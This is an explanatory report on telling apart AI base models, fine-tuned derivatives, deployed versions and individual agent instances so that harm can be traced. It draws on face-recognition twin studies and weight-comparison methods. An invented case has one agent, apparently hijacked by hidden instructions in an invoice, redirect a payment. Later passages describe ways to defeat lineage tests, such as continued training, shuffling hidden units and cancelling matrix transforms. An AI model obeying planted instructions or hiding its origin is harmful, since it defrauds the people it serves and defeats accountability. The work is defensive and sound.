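# Telling apart closely related AI models and agent instances for accountability

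## What has to be told apart, and for what purpose?

AI attribution means finding out which AI system produced an output, took an action or underlies a product. It draws on computer security, forensic science and law. Much of the technical research treats it as a copyright problem, because training a large model costs a great deal and anyone who obtains the finished file can rename it and sell it as their own work. The other main purpose is to investigate harm. AI systems now make purchases, send emails and run code, and according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), anyone investigating an incident has to find out which system caused it and who had authorised that system to act. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts the question "Which AI Did It?" before any question about who should answer for the damage. Attribution can also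 help a customer who suspects that a provider has secretly swapped an expensive model for a cheap one, or someone who needs to know whom to call to shut off a malfunctioning system.

Unlike an aircraft with a tail number, a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy exactly or alter slightly. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading public site for sharing models, and traced family trees that link modified models to their parents. Those trees depend on what uploaders choose to declare. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of the models on the site name a parent, so outsiders often have to infer it.

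### An invented case

Suppose a developer, Northfield, trains a language model called Heron. The model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what text it produces for a given input. Northfield started with random numbers and adjusted them using an enormous body of text, which makes Heron a base model. Northfield then publishes the weights, and anyone who copies them has a copy of Heron. Publishing them makes Heron an open-weight model, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download.

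Calder, an accounting software company, downloads Heron and trains it further on a smaller collection of bookkeeping conversations. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's existing weights. The result, Heron-Ledger, is a derivative of Heron. A legal publisher fine-tunes Heron on contracts and gets Heron-Legal. Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal are sibling models because they are different derivatives of the same base model.

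Fine-tuning is one of several ways to make a derivative. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32, so the model runs faster on cheaper machines. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, which therefore has more than one parent. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists fine-tuning, quantization and merging as relations a model can have to its base, along with the adapter, a small set of extra weights added on top of an unchanged model. A base model's lineage is the line of descent by weights that connects it to all of these derivatives.

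Calder could instead have distilled Heron, by putting a million questions to it and training a separate "student" model to imitate the answers. The student would pick up much of Heron's behaviour but none of its weights. Whether that makes it a derivative depends partly on the definition. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had to count a model as derived if its makers retrained, quantized or merged another model's weights, but not if they only reused its architecture or code. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for recognising copied models, also requires a derivative to inherit a substantial portion of the original's parameters, yet it includes distillation among the techniques that produce derivatives. It is clearer to use "lineage" only for descent by weights. Under any definition, though, a student that starts from a third company's weights has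 one parent by weights and another by behaviour.

Calder puts a quantized copy of Heron-Ledger on its servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send queries and get answers without exposing the model's weights. Ashdown, a property manager, subscribes and sets up forty AI agents to handle contractors' invoices. An agent here is an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Each of the forty is an agent instance, one running copy of the model with its own instructions, memory, tools and permissions. One of them changes a roofing firm's bank details and sends £180,000 to a stranger. By the time the roofer complains, several of the forty have finished their work and no longer exist.

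### Four questions, four parties

"Which AI did it?" is four questions here, and they have different answers.

| Question | Answer in the case | Nearest wrong answer | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which base model? | Heron | Another developer's base model | Northfield, the developer |
| Which derivative? | Heron-Ledger | Its sibling, Heron-Legal | Calder, as fine-tuner |
| Which deployed version? | The quantized copy, with Tuesday's settings | Last week's full-precision copy | Calder, as deployer |
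| Which running instance? | Agent 17 | Any of the other thirty-nine agents | Ashdown, the user that gave it its task and permissions |

An investigator needs to trace a fault to a party before anyone can argue about liability, though tracing it there doesn't by itself make that party liable. The level at which the fault arose also matters for the repair. If the fault was already in Heron, every derivative may share it, and Northfield has to warn many people. If Calder's fine-tuning made the model less cautious about bank details, Heron-Legal is probably fine and only Calder's customers are at risk.

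The deployed version can change while the product's name stays the same, so it is easy to overlook. It includes the weights and everything the deployer adds to them: the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each query), the settings that control how randomly the model picks the next word, and any documents the service looks up and feeds in. Shao and colleagues class these additions as parameter-independent techniques because they change the output without changing the weights. Calder can revise any of them overnight. It can also replace the weights. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that one product, such as ChatGPT, could run on different models behind the scenes.

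Agent 17 may have been the only one to open an invoice in which a fraudster had hidden instructions. In that case the other thirty-nine agents, with the same weights and settings, did nothing wrong, and even a perfect identification of the model would not show why agent 17 behaved differently. Chan and colleagues list user instructions, hijacking by an attacker and malfunction as reasons why instances of one system behave differently. They compare instances to aircraft, since some facts apply to one particular Boeing 747 and others to all of them.

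It isn't obvious what counts as one instance. Chan and colleagues tie an instance to a context window (the text that the model has in view) and an initial user, which makes it roughly a chat session, though regenerating a response within the session creates a new instance. They acknowledge that this working definition ignores memory, so it offers less help with an agent that keeps notes for months. Arbel and colleagues ask whether an agent and the seventeen copies it spawns are one actor or eighteen. Counting each copy separately is more useful for tracing a payment, since only one instance made the transfer.

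The number of companies filling the four roles can vary. In this story there are three, because Calder is both fine-tuner and deployer. If Calder had rented space from a hosting firm, different companies would have held those two roles. Chan and colleagues describe longer chains, in which one deployer runs a system for a second deployer, which modifies it and serves it to someone else.

### What there is to compare

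The easiest evidence to obtain is a name. Calder's price list may include the name Heron, and a request to a bank may arrive with the text "Heron-Ledger" attached. Neither proves much, because anyone can type a name, and Chan and colleagues note that an attacker could mimic the string in a request. Researchers have therefore looked for features that are harder to fake.

An intrinsic fingerprint is a feature that a model has without anyone planting it, such as a statistical regularity in its weights or a habit of phrasing in its answers. If Heron-Ledger has kept enough of Heron's intrinsic fingerprint, the resemblance is evidence that it descends from Heron. A planted fingerprint is one that the developer adds deliberately. For example, Northfield could have trained Heron before release to respond to a meaningless secret phrase with one fixed, odd word. If Heron-Ledger responds to the phrase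 with the same word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The drawback is that a developer cannot plant a fingerprint in copies it has already released.

An output watermark marks the text, not the model. Calder's servers could very slightly favour a secret set of words that changes as the text goes on. Readers would not notice, but someone with the key could count the favoured words and find more than chance would explain. That could tie an email to Calder's service, but it would not normally identify agent 17, because all forty agents share the same watermark.

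The literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Shao and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for intrinsic features and call anything planted in a model a watermark. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "fingerprinting" for both intrinsic and "invasive" methods, and the invasive ones include what others call model watermarks. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes the two terms as "often conflated", keeps "watermark" for generated text and divides model fingerprints into injected and intrinsic. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) follows the same usage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found the same secret-phrase method called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether somebody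 put the mark there on purpose and whether it is meant to identify a model or a piece of text.

Liu and colleagues distinguish planted marks from intrinsic features, a distinction that matters more for evidence. Planted marks allow keyed verification, in which the examiner checks for a specific signal chosen beforehand. If there are only intrinsic features to examine, the examiner can only judge similarity, and the conclusion is generally probabilistic.

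Access also limits what an examiner can compare. White-box testing uses the model's weights, while black-box testing uses only queries and answers. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box setting, with limited internal information. Northfield has white-box access to Heron but only black-box access to Heron-Ledger, unless Calder cooperates or a court compels it to. Ashdown, as a paying customer, can also send queries. The roofer has an unpaid invoice and perhaps an email. Even full access to the weights would not pick out agent 17, because all forty agents used the same ones. Identifying it requires records made at the time, such as logs or an agent ID, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes as at minimum a unique identifier for an agent instance.

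### From a score to a verdict

Most comparisons produce a number, and the terms for interpreting it come largely from biometrics, the measurement of faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether a model is Heron-Ledger. Identification is one-to-many, such as finding which of a thousand known models it is, if any. In both, a program extracts features from each item and computes a similarity score, which is higher when the items are more alike. A score above a set threshold is declared a match. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stress that the system's owner chooses that threshold to implement a policy.

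Similarity scores are easy to misread. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns that a similarity score is not a probability or a "percentage match"; some face recognition developers use a scale from 0 to 1, and others use one that runs to 19,000. A low score also does not prove that two photographs show different people or that two models are unrelated. A photograph may be blurred, and someone may have heavily altered a derivative model.

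An identification search can return the most similar candidate even when the true source is not in the collection, and the National Academies name this absence as the primary cause of false matches. False matches also increase with the size of the collection. If a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand, an examiner who runs it against all 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face analysis should expect about 1,860 false matches.

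A threshold has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different subjects that the test wrongly classifies as matches (papers on AI models call it the false positive rate). The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons within the same subject or lineage that the test wrongly classifies as non-matches. Suppose Calder compares Heron-Ledger with ten other models whose history it knows. The five from Heron's lineage score 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.52, and the five unrelated models score 0.61, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.22.

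| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.90 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Raising the threshold for calling two models related reduces false accusations but means missing more models that really are related. A company should want a high threshold before publicly accusing a rival, but can use a lower one to choose models for closer inspection.

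Researchers use the AUC to describe a test without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a true match scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. In the scores above, there are 25 ways to pair a relative with a stranger, and the relative scores higher in all but one (0.52 against 0.61), so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. Because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no careful accuser would use, many papers also report the share of true matches a test catches when its false match rate is fixed at a low level such as 1%.

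All of these figures depend on which models count as "different subjects". Suppose that among Heron's five relatives, the models scoring 0.95 and 0.81 are copies of Heron-Ledger and the other three are siblings. Calder now asks only which of these models are Heron-Ledger. The scores stay the same, but siblings now count as wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.70, two of the three siblings pass as matches. At 0.90 no sibling passes, but one of the two copies fails. Face recognition has the same trouble with identical twins. Between copies and siblings alone, the AUC is 0.83. Adding the five strangers back raises it to 0.94, and with fifty low-scoring strangers it would reach 0.99, although the test would be no better at telling Heron-Ledger from its siblings.

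## What do identical twins show about false matches?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from companies and universities and publishes their error rates. The best algorithms make very few mistakes when comparing unrelated people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports that when NIST tested more than 200 algorithms on twins, hardly any could tell identical twins apart. The few that could were so inaccurate that they also failed to match two photographs of the same person.

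### The 2022 test

The researchers had 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Staff from West Virginia University had taken high-quality portraits of 546 pairs at Twins Days, a yearly festival in Ohio. Images of the other 152 pairs came from US travel and immigration records, and most were hurried webcam shots. Only the festival data include whether each pair is identical or fraternal (grown from two eggs and sharing about half their genes), so the error rates for each type of twin come from those portraits.

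NIST did not set the thresholds on twins. It used mugshots of strangers of the same sex and chose, for each algorithm, the score that gave a false match rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. It then compared each twin with his or her sibling at that same threshold. These are the results for five algorithms that do well on mugshots:

| Algorithm | False non-match rate, mugshots | False match rate, identical twins | False match rate, same-sex fraternal twins | False match rate, different-sex fraternal twins |
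|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensetime-006 | 0.0021 | 0.996 | 0.812 | 0.029 |
| sensetime-005 | 0.0021 | 0.996 | 0.790 | 0.029 |
| paravision-010 | 0.0021 | 0.995 | 0.783 | 0.044 |
| psl-009 | 0.0021 | 0.995 | 0.848 | 0.162 |
| idemia-008 | 0.0022 | 0.996 | 0.783 | 0.059 |

An algorithm with a false match rate of 0.996 for identical twins wrongly matches them in 249 of every 250 comparisons. The exceptions were images in which the twins looked different, for example because of face shape or a hat. Same-sex fraternal twins, who are no closer genetically than ordinary siblings, were still wrongly matched about four times in five. Even the lowest false match rate for a brother and sister, 0.029, is 290 times the rate for strangers.

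The results for fraternal twins are less certain than those for identical twins. About 90% of the festival images show identical twins, which leaves roughly 230 images of same-sex fraternal twins and 100 of different-sex ones. Some records also listed A as the twin of B but B as the twin of C, and some pairs disagreed about whether they were identical. NIST discarded many images because of these errors. These problems cast little doubt on the result for identical twins, which is based on about 3,100 images and hardly varies among the accurate algorithms.

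### Why a higher threshold and better algorithms did not help

Requiring a higher score before declaring a match is not a workable way to rule out identical twins, because they mostly score no lower than two photographs of one person. In the score distributions that Hanaoka and colleagues plotted, two festival portraits of the same person scored highest. Two mugshots of the same person came next, with identical twins similarly high and same-sex fraternal twins only a little behind. A threshold high enough to reject the twins would also have rejected a great many genuine matches, raising the false non-match rate to what the researchers call "operationally useless levels".

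The festival portraits probably make the problem look easier than it is. Each person's two pictures were taken on the same day, so hair, age and lighting hardly changed. A threshold set on those pictures alone might rely on a narrow gap between one person's scores and a twin's, but that gap would close when the algorithm compared a traveller with a passport photograph taken years earlier. *Distinguishing Identical Twins by Face Recognition*, an earlier study of 126 identical pairs by Phillips, Flynn and colleagues, included 24 pairs with photographs taken a year apart, which is closer to how people use face recognition.

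Hanaoka and colleagues also found that algorithms with lower error rates on mugshots did no better on same-sex twins. One likely reason is that an algorithm improves on mugshots by learning to ignore changes between pictures of the same person and detect the differences in facial structure that separate strangers. Identical twins share that structure. Many of the algorithms also shrink or compress an image before analysing it, to save time, which removes the pores and fine skin texture that differ between twins. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that future algorithms use skin texture, which needs at least 120 pixels between the eyes. The festival portraits have about 800, but around 95% of the immigration images have fewer than 120.

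The usual benchmarks also give developers almost no reason to fix the problem. Grother (2026), one of the NIST researchers, says in the talk *Face Recognition* that 0.7% of Americans are an identical twin. A database of a million Americans would therefore contain at most about 3,500 identical pairs, among some 500 billion possible pairs of people. If an algorithm had a false match rate of 0.0001 on everyone else and confused every pair of identical twins, its overall rate would be 0.000100007, a difference that nobody comparing products on that rate would notice.

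Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reports that NIST's reorganised testing programme of 2023 included a separate track for twins. In a June 2026 talk, Grother showed current algorithms finding a 2004 portrait among 12 million others, but still listed twins among the exceptions to the claim that face search works. He also suggested that people may do better than algorithms on twins if the pictures are good enough. The rates in the table are for algorithms submitted by February 2022, none of which was claimed to be able to tell twins apart. An algorithm designed to do so could do better.

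### What a match is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on how much a match proves. It is the probability of the evidence if two items share a source, divided by its probability if they do not. When the evidence is simply that an algorithm declared a match, the formula is

likelihood ratio = (1 − false non-match rate) ÷ false match rate.

The algorithm sensetime-006 has a false non-match rate of 0.0021, so it matches two pictures of the same person 0.9979 of the time. That number stays the same whoever else might be in the photograph. The number underneath it does not:

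| The other person who might be in the photograph | False match rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger of the same sex | 0.0001 | 9,979 |
| A fraternal twin of the other sex | 0.029 | 34 |
| A fraternal twin of the same sex | 0.812 | 1.2 |
| An identical twin | 0.996 | 1.002 |

These calculations are illustrative, because the 0.9979 comes from mugshots and the twin rates come from festival portraits. If both rates were measured on the same pictures, the last ratio might differ slightly but would still be close to 1.

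Suppose the police have a shop camera's picture of a thief, and the only suspects are identical twin brothers, each equally likely to be guilty. If the algorithm matches the picture to the elder brother, the probability that he did it rises only from 50% to 50.05%. The match is very good evidence that one of the brothers was in the shop, but almost no evidence about which one. A non-match would not clear the elder brother either, because it favours his innocence by only about 2 to 1. If the other suspect were a stranger instead of his twin, it would do so by more than 470 to 1.

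### Fingers, irises and DNA

Identical twins have the same genes, but genes do not determine every detail of a body. The Washington State Twin Registry's *Do Identical Twins Have Identical Fingerprints?* explains that fingerprint patterns form between the 13th and 19th weeks in the womb, where blood pressure, nutrition and the length of the umbilical cord can affect them. Twins tend to have similar loops and whorls, but the points where individual ridges end, meet or fork are different, and examiners use those points to identify a finger.

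Daugman and Downing (2020), in *Broken Symmetries, Random Morphogenesis, and Biometric Distance*, summarise a 2002 study by Jain and colleagues of fingerprint matching in identical twins. At a threshold that missed 3.5% of true matches, the false match rate was 0.3% for unrelated people and 1% for identical twins. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore about 320 against a stranger and about 97 against a twin. When the alternative was a stranger, a match from that fingerprint system was much weaker evidence than a face match, but when the alternative was a twin, it was almost a hundred times stronger. Later studies that Daugman and Downing cite found the same loss of accuracy for fraternal twins, which is hard to explain by genes alone.

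Irises distinguish identical twins even better. The standard algorithm turns each iris into a 2,048-bit code and calculates the fraction of bits that differ between two codes, called the Hamming distance. Unrelated irises differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Because people tilt their heads, the program tries several rotations and keeps the lowest distance, which reduces the average for unrelated irises to about 0.45. Two irises count as a match only if the distance is around 0.33 or less.

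Daugman and Downing applied this algorithm to 100 pairs of twins photographed at a festival in Beijing. The average distance between one twin's eye and the other's on the same side was 0.4478, compared with 0.4512 for unrelated eyes. The gap is less than a fifth of the standard deviation but statistically significant, so twins' irises are very slightly more alike than strangers'. However, the team that collected the images judged the twins identical from their faces, without DNA tests, and about 26,000 comparisons between twins are far too few to measure a false match rate of one in several million.

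*Analysis of Iris Images from Twins Day* (Matey, Grother and Quinn, 2020), a smaller NIST study, found no significant difference between twins and unrelated people with either of two commercial algorithms. It had only 12 people and 80 comparisons between identical twins, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one found in Beijing.

Identical twins' irises do look alike. Hollingsworth (2010), in *Similarity of Iris Texture Between Identical Twins*, showed untrained volunteers pairs of irises for three seconds each and asked whether they came from twins or from unrelated people. The volunteers were right more than 81% of the time. Daugman and Downing explain why an algorithm can still separate twins easily. The filters that analyse an iris image measure two things at each point: how strong the pattern is, and its phase, meaning how the light and dark bands line up. Strength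 reflects how coarse or fine the texture is, which genes influence. The iris code discards strength and keeps only phase, which depends on accidents of development. An algorithm that used colour and texture would find twins similar, even from the same photographs.

Whether DNA can distinguish identical twins depends on how much of it a laboratory reads. A standard forensic profile records the lengths of short repeated sequences at a couple of dozen places in the genome. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and normally have the same profile, so a profile match is no better than a face match at telling them apart. After the embryo splits, however, each twin's cells make their own copying errors as they divide. A laboratory that sequences both twins' whole genomes can sometimes find a few mutations that only one of them carries. These help a detective only if the laboratory has samples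 from both twins and the tissue left at the scene contains such a mutation.

### How collisions grow with the population

These rates all describe a single comparison between two people. A government checking its records for duplicate registrations has to compare everyone with everyone else, so even a very low false match rate can produce false matches. Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, treats this as a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

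A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has the same independent chance of a false match, written FMR, the probability that no pair falsely matches is

(1 − FMR)^(N(N − 1)/2).

Daugman asks how large N must be for this to fall below one half. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − FMR) is very close to −FMR when FMR is small, gives

N²/2 × FMR ≈ 0.693, or N ≈ √(1.386 / FMR).

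At a false match rate of one in 1,000, which Daugman calls a good benchmark for face recognition under varied conditions, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to produce at least one false match. The group contains 703 pairs, and the chance that none of them falsely match is 0.999 to the power of 703, or 0.495. At the stricter rate NIST used in the twins test, one in 10,000, the group would need 119 people. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so a group ten times larger needs a false match rate about a hundred times lower to keep the same chance of a false match.

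| False match rate per comparison | Group in which a false match becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 people |
| 1 in 10,000 | 119 people |
| 1 in a million | 1,177 people |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.2 million people |

*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) likewise concludes that the birthday problem is a serious difficulty for current biometric systems as databases grow. India had to solve it when it enrolled 1.4 billion people in a national identity scheme, since anyone who registered twice could collect benefits twice. Daugman argues that irises contain enough randomness for this and faces do not. An iris code has about 245 bits of randomness, equivalent to 245 coin tosses. If a system requires both eyes to match with no more than 29% of bits disagreeing, the chance of a false match is about 10⁻²⁰, and the formula gives a safe population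 of around 12 billion.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally likely to match, but relatives are more likely to match than strangers. A face recognition algorithm might have a false match rate of one in a trillion for strangers and still be unable to tell identical twins apart. In a database of a million Americans, it would produce an average of 0.5 false matches between strangers and about 3,500 between twins. Lowering the rate for strangers further would not reduce the number of false matches between twins.

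Measuring such low rates also requires very accurate records. If one person among N has registered under two names, a correct match between the two entries is counted as a false one, and Daugman shows that the measured false match rate cannot then fall below 2/N², however good the algorithm is. NIST avoided this by making 1.2 trillion comparisons between iris images from two populations so far apart in geography and occupation that nobody could belong to both. At a threshold of 0.33, Daugman had predicted one false match in 3.1 million comparisons, and NIST measured one in 3.4 million.

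### Applying this to AI models

The invented siblings Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal are in much the same position as the brothers in the shop. A vendor might show that its test never falsely matches Heron-Ledger with any of a thousand unrelated models. This would be equivalent to the mugshot result, and the test could still have a false match rate of 99.6% on Heron-Legal. Anyone who wants to use the test to single out Heron-Ledger should measure its errors on the closest relatives available and report them separately for each degree of relationship, as NIST did. The rates could differ between siblings with light fine-tuning, siblings with heavy fine-tuning, and quantized copies.

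The choice of feature should depend on when the feature arose. Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal both inherited whatever Heron learned in its original training, so only a feature that changed during fine-tuning can separate them. An inherited feature is the right one for testing whether Heron-Ledger descends from Heron, and changes made during fine-tuning make that test harder. One object can supply both kinds of feature. The texture of an iris helps to show that two people are twins, and the phase of its pattern helps to show which twin is which. Success at one task may not carry over to the other, so a method with an excellent record of detecting copied models may be useless for telling the copies apart.

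A statement about a match should also specify which alternatives were tested. Apple advertises a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID and, as Grother points out in the talk, adds that the probability is higher for twins and for siblings who look alike. Without that caveat, someone with an identical twin would badly overestimate how secure their phone was. "The test matched this service to Heron-Ledger with a false match rate of one in 10,000" is incomplete in the same way. A court would want to know whether that rate came from comparisons with other companies' models or with other versions of Heron.

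Bad labels may be a worse problem for models than for people. A researcher who wants pairs of unrelated models can download them from Hugging Face, but most models there are listed without a parent model. Some of the supposedly unrelated pairs will be undeclared relatives, so correct matches will look like errors. The researcher may then raise the threshold to remove these apparent errors and miss real relatives. A remedy similar to the one NIST used for irises is to take the unrelated models from developers known to have trained their own from random starting weights.

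### Where the analogy fails

Identical twins always differ in some way, so better measurement could one day separate every pair. It will never separate two exact copies of a model's weights, because the likelihood ratio between identical copies is exactly 1 for every test of the weights, including tests not yet invented. To single out one of Ashdown's forty agents, an investigator has to look at what happened to each after it started running, just as a detective would ask the twin brothers where they were that evening.

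Investigators can match exact copies of a model more easily than photographs of a person. Two photographs of the same person are never identical, so face recognition has to allow for some difference, and that allowance lets a twin pass as the same person. An examiner with access to two unaltered model files can compare them bit by bit, without a similarity score. Once someone changes one of the files, the examiner has to allow for some difference again, and a closely related model can pass as the same one.

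The most serious weakness of comparing models to twins is probably that a model is easy to change. The twins at the festival were volunteers who had no reason to fool anybody, and they could not have changed their fingerprints anyway. A company that has taken someone else's model can keep training it until a known test stops matching. It could also adjust a model to resemble a rival's. Biometrics has equivalents of both, which Grother describes as evasion and spoofing. It also has an equivalent of merging models, the morphed passport photograph that resembles two people. An error rate measured on models whose makers had nothing to hide is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in a dispute, where one side may have prepared for the test.

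Close relatives are also far more common among models than identical twins are among people. Fewer than one American in a hundred has an identical twin, so a detective can usually ignore the possibility. A popular open-weight model can have a great many derivatives, and people building products are likely to start from a popular model. An investigator who finds a match to Heron-Ledger therefore always needs to rule out the ordinary possibility that it came from another derivative of Heron.

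Daugman and Downing remark that identical twins look more like each other at any given age than either looks like their own younger self. Similarly, if its owner keeps retraining Heron-Ledger, this month's version could be more like a sibling model than like the version that was running when the harm occurred. If an examiner tests the current version and finds no match, the earlier version could still be responsible.

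On the other hand, an examiner can usually get much more evidence from a model than from a face. At the resolution most cameras provide, another photograph of a twin mostly shows the same shared features again. A model will answer thousands of questions, and the examiner can choose ones on which siblings are likely to disagree, so small differences can add up. Suppose each answer is only 1.1 times as probable from Heron-Ledger as from Heron-Legal. If a hundred answers each supplied that much independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000. Independence matters here because a hundred questions that all probe the same habit may provide little more evidence than one.

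## Can weights show that one model descends from another?

Weights are strong evidence of descent when an examiner can read both models' files. In tests on public models, the best methods have identified nearly every derivative and hardly ever matched two models with separate origins. These methods are much weaker at showing which of several close relatives a model came from, and they cannot detect distillation.

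### Why unrelated models have unrelated weights

A large base model starts with so many random weights that two independent starts are almost certain to be nearly uncorrelated. A single matrix (grid) of weights in a medium-sized language model can hold 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. The correlation between two random lists of that length typically differs from zero by only about 0.0002.

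Training changes the weights of both models, but nothing in training makes those weights more similar, even if the models learn to behave alike. Much of a language model consists of layers of hidden units. Each unit adds up the layer's inputs using one set of weights and passes the result on using another. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900 in the same layer and moves all their weights with them, the model gives exactly the same answers. Depending on its random starting weights, another model may therefore use any of thousands of units for the job that unit 5 does in the first.

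A model's random starting weights also have lasting effects. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models and recorded which token (a word or piece of a word) each model predicted most often. For one model with 1.2 billion weights it was token 23,062, and for the same design with different random starting weights it was token 20,694. Traces of these preferences remained after training.

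Training two models on the same data does not make their weights alike either. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the weights at four points in training and found no clear sign of a relationship. They made the last comparison after 18 billion tokens, which is early in training for a model of this size, so a full-length run would be a stronger test.

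Fine-tuning begins with finished weights and usually changes them very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.9998 between the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and those of Nous-Hermes, a public fine-tune of it, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. Some derivatives go through much more training. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta used to train Llama 2. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that most evaluations of lineage methods test them on fine-tuned models, where detection is easier, and so may give a false sense of safety.

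### Cosine similarity

The simplest comparison writes out the weights of each model as one long list and measures the angle between the two lists. For lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

The cosine between two lists of weights is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If four of Heron's weights are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes the second to −0.2, the cosine between the old and new lists is 0.995. Unrelated models could score this high by chance on four weights, but practically never on millions.

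Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on seven families of models in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. With a threshold of 0.5, their method matched 91.7% of 84 related pairs and none of the 588 unrelated pairs. The average score was 0.906 for related pairs and 0.034 for unrelated ones.

The comparison assumes that the weight in a given position has the same function in both models. Shuffling the hidden units breaks that assumption without affecting the model's answers. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.39 between Llama 2 and a shuffled copy. Pruning, which removes weights or whole units to make a model smaller, can leave matrices of different sizes that no longer line up. Two models that other developers had pruned from Llama 2 scored zero.

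### Standard-deviation curves

A summary of each layer can avoid the need to line up individual weights. For a matrix in layer l with n weights, the standard deviation is

σₗ = √[(1/n) Σ (wᵢ − w̄)²],

where w̄ is the average weight. An examiner calculates it for the same kind of matrix in every layer, giving a curve such as 0.021, 0.024, 0.023 and so on through the depth of the model. The similarity score is the correlation between the two models' curves. Shuffling the weights within a matrix does not change their spread, so it does not affect the curve.

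The drawback is that a model with 32 layers gives a curve with only 32 points, and unrelated models can have curves of similar shape. Bin Adil and Aamir give typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derivatives. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore much weaker evidence of descent than a cosine similarity of 0.9 between millions of weights.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses a closely related signal called the spectral trace, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. When the average weight is close to zero, as it normally is, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so it gives nearly the same correlation. The paper's improvement over the earlier method probably comes mostly from including more kinds of matrix.

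The spectral trace distinguished pairs of unrelated models from pairs of different sizes in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, better than older methods did. This helps in guessing who made a model, but whether one model descends from another is a different question. Two sizes of a model normally start from separate random weights, so a test of copying should give them a low score. Chen and colleagues criticize one older method for scoring such pairs as low as unrelated models, but in a dispute about copied weights, a low score would usually be correct.

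### Singular values

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions more than others. Its singular values are the amounts of stretch along a set of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. They come from writing the matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the singular values. Rotating or shuffling the rows or columns changes U and V but leaves the singular values alone.

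GhostSpec, a method by Wang and colleagues, compares the largest singular values because these should survive fine-tuning. Earlier research cited in their paper found that the largest values carry much of what a model learned in its original training, while fine-tuning mainly affects directions with small ones.

It also guards against a trick involving the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These layers multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix. Someone could multiply the first by an arbitrary invertible matrix and the second by a matching inverse, so that the two changes cancel out. Each matrix would look new, but their product would be the same. GhostSpec takes singular values from the products

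W_q W_kᵀ and W_v W_o,

where the second pair are the "value" and "output" matrices. It keeps the r largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and calculates the average squared difference between the two models:

d = (1/r) Σ (ŝ_A,ₖ − ŝ_B,ₖ)².

If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm looks for the pairing of layers with the smallest total difference. The shuffled copy of Llama 2 scored 0.98 on GhostSpec, compared with 0.39 on cosine similarity. The two pruned models that had earlier scored zero scored about 0.9 on GhostSpec.

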